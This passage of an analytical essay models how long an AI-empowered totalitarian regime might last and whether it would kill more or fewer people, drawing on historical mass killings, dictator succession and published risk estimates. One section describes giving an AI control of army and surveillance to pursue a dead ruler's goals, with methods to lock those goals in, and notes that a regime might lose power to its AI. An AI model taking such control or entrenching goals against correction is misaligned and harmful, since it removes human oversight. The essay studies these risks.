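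Averages understate the long-run difference. If the other hazards are cut to a tenth, the regime has a 16 percent chance of lasting a century with the outside check and a 40 percent chance without it.

The reduction to a tenth is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how AI would change these hazards. There are reasons to expect a large reduction. Surveillance could expose a conspiracy before it had enough members to act. 80,000 Hours notes that military leaders have sometimes refused unjust orders, which autonomous weapons would not do. But the same technology could help opponents share information, and the few people who controlled the weapons could use them in a coup.

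### What the model leaves out

The 43 cases are episodes of killing, not regimes. Stalin's government survived the end of several waves of killing, so episodes can end at a much higher rate than governments fall. The share of regimes that foreign armies overthrow could be larger or smaller than 9 percent.

The model also treats the 16 killings that ended as planned as if something had stopped them. AI would not make such endings rarer, and might bring them about sooner by helping the killers find their victims. Without those 16, foreign armies account for 4 of the remaining 27 endings.

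The figure of 4 out of 43 also leaves out foreign influence on other endings, such as some strategic shifts and the Rwandan rebels' victory. The table shows how the result changes if more endings are credited to outsiders. The last two rows deliberately give outsiders too much credit, since some domestic forces won with little foreign help.

| Endings that depend on an outside check | Share | Effect of losing it, other hazards unchanged | Effect if AI has cut other hazards to a tenth |
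|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign interventions only | 4 of 43 | × 1.10 | × 2.0 |
| The same, without endings as planned | 4 of 27 | × 1.17 | × 2.7 |
| All defeats, foreign and domestic | 11 of 43 | × 1.34 | × 4.4 |
| All defeats and half of the strategic shifts | 19 of 43 | × 1.79 | × 8.9 |

The hazards also affect one another. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 found enough allies only once Germany was losing, so safety from defeat would have made a coup less likely. But an outside threat can also hold a regime together. Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Caplan's summary at Econlib, argued that in a world without rival governments, a would-be despot would lack the external enemy he needs as an excuse for taking extraordinary powers. That seems right about how dictators gain power, but it is much less reassuring about a dictator who already has it.

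A dictator's risk of losing power also changes over time, as the philosopher Anders Sandberg describes in a podcast interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). New dictators have many enemies and often fall quickly. Those who get rid of their rivals then face a low risk for a long time, though it rises slowly as they age. A regime that had lasted long enough to build decisive AI superiority would probably have survived the years when it was most likely to fall, so the average risk across all regimes would overstate its chance of falling soon.

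### When the ruler dies

Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian states. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

Yet a dictator's death rarely brings down his government. *When Dictators Die*, by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, examines all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime stayed intact through the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when dictators left office in any other way, including coups, civil wars and foreign intervention. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary from Michigan State University, explains that a ruler who dies in office usually has loyal followers, who want to agree on a successor quickly to keep their privileges.

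These findings do not contradict Caplan, because a regime can survive and still kill fewer people. The communist parties of the Soviet Union and China both outlived their worst rulers by decades. Whether a successor stops the killing matters more to potential victims than whether the ruling party keeps power. But the evidence that succession reduces killing comes mostly from those two countries, and North Korea's camps have outlasted two successions.

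Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. The model estimates how much a factor such as age raises the chance of losing power at any given time, without assuming how that chance would otherwise change. Dictators in his data ruled for about 12 years on average, and he estimated that they would have ruled about four years longer without aging. He explains that relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and that most are brought down by the ambitious people around them.

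In the constant-hazard model, an increase from 12 years to 16 corresponds to ageing causing a quarter of all endings. That is more than the 9 percent for foreign intervention, although the first figure is for rulers and the second is for episodes of killing. Ageing may also matter more now than it did in Sandberg's data. Nyrup, a researcher at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders is still about 55. Better medicine may be helping dictators live longer, or they may have become better at avoiding removal.

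Caplan said on the same podcast that there was an 80 percent chance Stalin would still be ruling if he had not aged. For that to be true in 2018, 65 years after his death, his risk of losing power would have to average about a third of 1 percent a year. A ruler with the constant yearly risk implied by Sandberg's average of 16 years in power would have had less than a 2 percent chance of lasting that long. Stalin was far more secure than the average dictator, so his chances were surely better than that, but 80 percent seems much too high for someone whose closest associates had good reason to fear him.

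Sandberg's average is not very reassuring about the worst cases, though. Suppose 98 percent of rulers who did not age lasted 16 years and the other 2 percent lasted a thousand. The average would be about 36 years, and the 2 percent would account for more than half of all the years people spent under such rulers. No one could tell from existing data whether any ruler could last that long, because every ruler so far has aged.

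AI could also take over from a ruler who did die. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator might give an AI system control of the army, surveillance and cyber forces, and instruct it to pursue his goals after his death. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution could keep such goals from drifting. It could store them in many places and use digital error correction to detect and repair copying mistakes. For difficult decisions, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, with no experiences that might have changed its values. It could also ask many slightly different copies and follow the majority.

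All of this assumes that the regime can build AI that reliably does what its builders intend, and nobody yet knows how to do that for very advanced systems. Finnveden and colleagues think enough time and effort would probably solve the problem. A regime that handed its army over to AI too early might lose power to it, and the AI would not necessarily treat the regime's subjects any better.

### Whether it would kill more people or fewer

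The number of people a regime kills depends mostly on why it kills, so a regime that lasts twice as long does not necessarily kill twice as many. The Khmer Rouge killed about 21 percent of Cambodia's population in under four years. At the same rate, and ignoring births, nearly half the population would have died within ten years. A regime that wants to destroy one minority may finish within months, and would then kill more people only if it chose new victims.

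One can think of the decision as a comparison. Rulers will kill a group if:

I + T > L + D + F

Here I is the value they place on destroying the group for its own sake, and T is how threatening they think it is. On the other side, L is the labour and taxes they would lose, D is the danger that soldiers refuse or people revolt, and F is the foreign punishment they expect. Decisive AI superiority would reduce T and F. AI that could replace workers and soldiers would also reduce L and D.

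The result depends on how much the regime hates the group (I). Suppose one regime hates a group (I = 2) and fears it a little (T = 3), but would lose 6 in total by killing it. It holds back, because I + T is 5, which is less than 6. A second regime feels no hatred (I = 0) but great fear (T = 7), so it kills. Suppose AI then removes the fear in both cases and cuts the total loss to 0.5. The first regime starts killing, because 2 is more than 0.5. The second has no reason to continue.

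#### Reasons to expect fewer deaths

Much of the evidence suggests that governments often kill because they feel threatened. Chesler and Verdeja found that battlefield losses and coups were the strongest triggers of mass killing. The Khmer Rouge leaders attacked their own Eastern Zone after a Vietnamese incursion humiliated them, and Guatemala's army stopped killing the Maya once it thought it had control. A government that felt completely safe would have fewer such reasons to kill.

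Security also gives rulers a reason to look after their country. In *No Country for Old Men*, an economic model of ageing dictators with data from 116 countries, growth falls when a ruler expects to lose power or die soon. A ruler who expects to benefit from the economy for decades has less reason to plunder it today. This supports the argument only indirectly, since some regimes have achieved growth while committing mass killing. It also assumes that the ruler's wealth depends on his people's work.

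Better information may also make violence more selective, because a regime that can identify its real opponents does not need to kill whole villages to reach them. Amin's soldiers often killed people because of rumours and denunciations. The political scientist Anita Gohdes found that during Syria's civil war the government used more targeted violence where people had internet access, and more indiscriminate violence where access was limited.

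A regime that killed fewer people would not necessarily persecute them less. From 2017 China detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, a region it watches closely, and births there fell sharply. The UN's human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's conduct might amount to crimes against humanity. There is no good evidence of mass killing on the scale seen in Cambodia. But measures to prevent births can amount to genocide, so a secure regime could commit genocide while killing few people.

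#### Reasons to expect more deaths

On Browning's account, German leaders made crucial decisions about murdering the Jews while they thought the Soviet Union was beaten, and their plans for after victory would have killed or expelled many millions more. Fear is therefore a poor explanation for the Nazi case. Success gives a regime whose ideology calls for destroying a group the opportunity to do so.

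Some regimes have also killed huge numbers of people in peacetime. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions, mostly because officials kept taking grain to meet targets that the leadership would not abandon. Mao does not seem to have wanted to destroy the peasants as a group, but he had so much control of the country that nobody could make him change course in time.

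Rulers can also imagine threats. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's police executed nearly 700,000 people, although no rebellion threatened his rule. Some historians think he feared that hidden enemies would help a foreign invader. If they are right, safety from invasion might have made him less murderous, but he had already shown that he could find enemies almost anywhere. Perfect surveillance might calm such a ruler, or it might give him millions of private complaints to treat as treason.

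The strongest reason to expect more killing is that a regime with very capable AI might not need people. Finnveden and colleagues think that AGI could perform every task an institution needs to survive. Past rulers needed farmers, factory workers, tax collectors and soldiers, and this need has sometimes protected victims. The death rate among Soviet prisoners of war fell in 1942 as German officials began to want them as workers. The Łódź ghetto survived until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in occupied Poland, partly because its workshops supplied the German army.

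Forced labour gave Jews unreliable protection, because it delayed their murder without changing the regime's aim of killing them. In November 1943 the SS shot about 42,000 Jews in the Lublin district in two days, many of them in labour camps that were producing goods for the war. The SS feared more uprisings after a recent prisoner revolt at Sobibor.

Rulers who do not need their people face one less obstacle to killing them, but that does not by itself give them a motive. The monarchies of Kuwait and Qatar get most of their income from oil and gas and depend little on taxing their citizens. They have mostly bought loyalty with public jobs and free services. Their example is only partly encouraging, because these rulers have no wish to be rid of their citizens.

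The typical murderous government would probably kill fewer people if nobody could threaten it, because most such governments seem to have killed to keep or extend their control. But regimes like Nazi Germany would probably kill more. Since they account for a very large share of all the deaths, the expected number of deaths might rise even if most governments became less likely to kill.

### Estimates of lasting totalitarianism

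Most published estimates concern something worse than one unbeatable regime. Clare, in his essay for 80,000 Hours, estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses:

25% × 25% × 5% ≈ 0.3%

The first is the chance that AI or other technology makes it possible to entrench a regime permanently, the second is the chance that a leader or group tries, and the third is the chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The result is about 1 in 330, but he is very uncertain about all three numbers.

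He sets the last probability low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so his estimate already includes an outside check. If nobody could defeat the regime, 5 percent would be too low. A 50 percent chance of success would raise the total to about 3 percent, or 1 in 32, although there is no better evidence for 50 percent than for 5.

David Althaus, who studies the danger from malevolent leaders, thinks Clare was too optimistic. His reply quotes a figure of 1 in 30,000 for a totalitarian regime that controls the world indefinitely, about 90 times lower than the essay's present figure. Althaus was probably answering an earlier version, since 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, a copy of the essay on a discussion forum, mentions changes made after early feedback.

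Althaus's main objection still applies to the new figure. Clare expects most countries to work against a totalitarian superpower, but autocracies often cooperate. Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan were allies, and Althaus sees a looser alliance today among Russia, China, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. He puts autocracies' share of world output at perhaps 20 to 25 percent and suggests, as a naive extrapolation, that a group of them might control a similar share of humanity's future. Other states might tolerate this out of respect for sovereignty or to avoid paying for a war.

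Althaus therefore thinks there may be more than a 1 percent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a sizeable part of the future and cause immense suffering indefinitely. His extrapolation assumes that today's autocracies will not reform or collapse, though many past ones did. His estimate doesn't really conflict with Clare's 0.3 percent, because it includes regimes that rule only part of the world. That also makes it more relevant to a genocidal regime that domestic opponents cannot defeat.

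Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. An earlier 80,000 Hours profile called the risk much lower. If the risk is spread evenly, Caplan's estimate is about 0.5 percent per century, which is closer to Clare's 0.3 percent than the 5 percent figure suggests.

Caplan's estimate depends heavily on whether other countries exist. He puts the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25 percent, 250 times higher, if it falls to one. His overall estimate of 5 percent therefore implies at most a 20 percent chance of a single world state, since 25 percent of 20 percent is already 5 percent.

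Caplan acknowledges that these are guesses, and a world with only one country would differ from today's in other ways besides having no foreign armies. But the hazard model somewhat supports the idea that the outside check matters most over very long durations. A regime with a 10 percent chance of ending each year would need to cut that chance by a factor of about 140, to 0.07 percent, to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. It could not do that if foreign armies kept defeating such regimes at anything close to the past rate.

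### Comparison with extinction

Clare writes that stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction, or worse, because millions or billions of people would live in terrible conditions with very little hope of change. Finnveden and colleagues think locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. But they add that some stability might be good, for example if it protected basic human rights.

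Althaus also worries about rulers who want people to suffer, whether they are sadists who enjoy inflicting pain or fanatics who think wrongdoers deserve it. In a pilot survey he ran, 22 percent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners. This is weak evidence, and agreeing with a statement is very different from building such a place. Still, a ruler who held that view and had very advanced technology could cause far more suffering than one who merely wanted to stay in power. People who care most about preventing extreme suffering would consider such a future worse than extinction.

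Others are less worried. Sandberg thinks that reducing existential risk probably matters more than slowing ageing, but he does not consider immortal dictators a serious reason to avoid longer lives. Caplan has written that he has never lost sleep over his own scenario, and that nuclear war is the only catastrophe in the book that worries him.

Whether a lasting regime would be worse than extinction depends on how it treated the people it did not kill. Althaus concedes that most people in China today are probably doing fairly well, leaving aside political prisoners and the Uyghurs. A regime that murdered a minority but left everyone else in tolerable conditions would have committed one of the worst crimes possible, yet most of the survivors would presumably rather be alive. A regime that kept most people in agony could be worse than extinction.

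Extinction is also permanent, whereas a regime might fall. Even with the outside check gone and every other hazard cut to a tenth, the regime in the model has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of surviving for a thousand years. It could still kill millions of people in the century or so before it fell.
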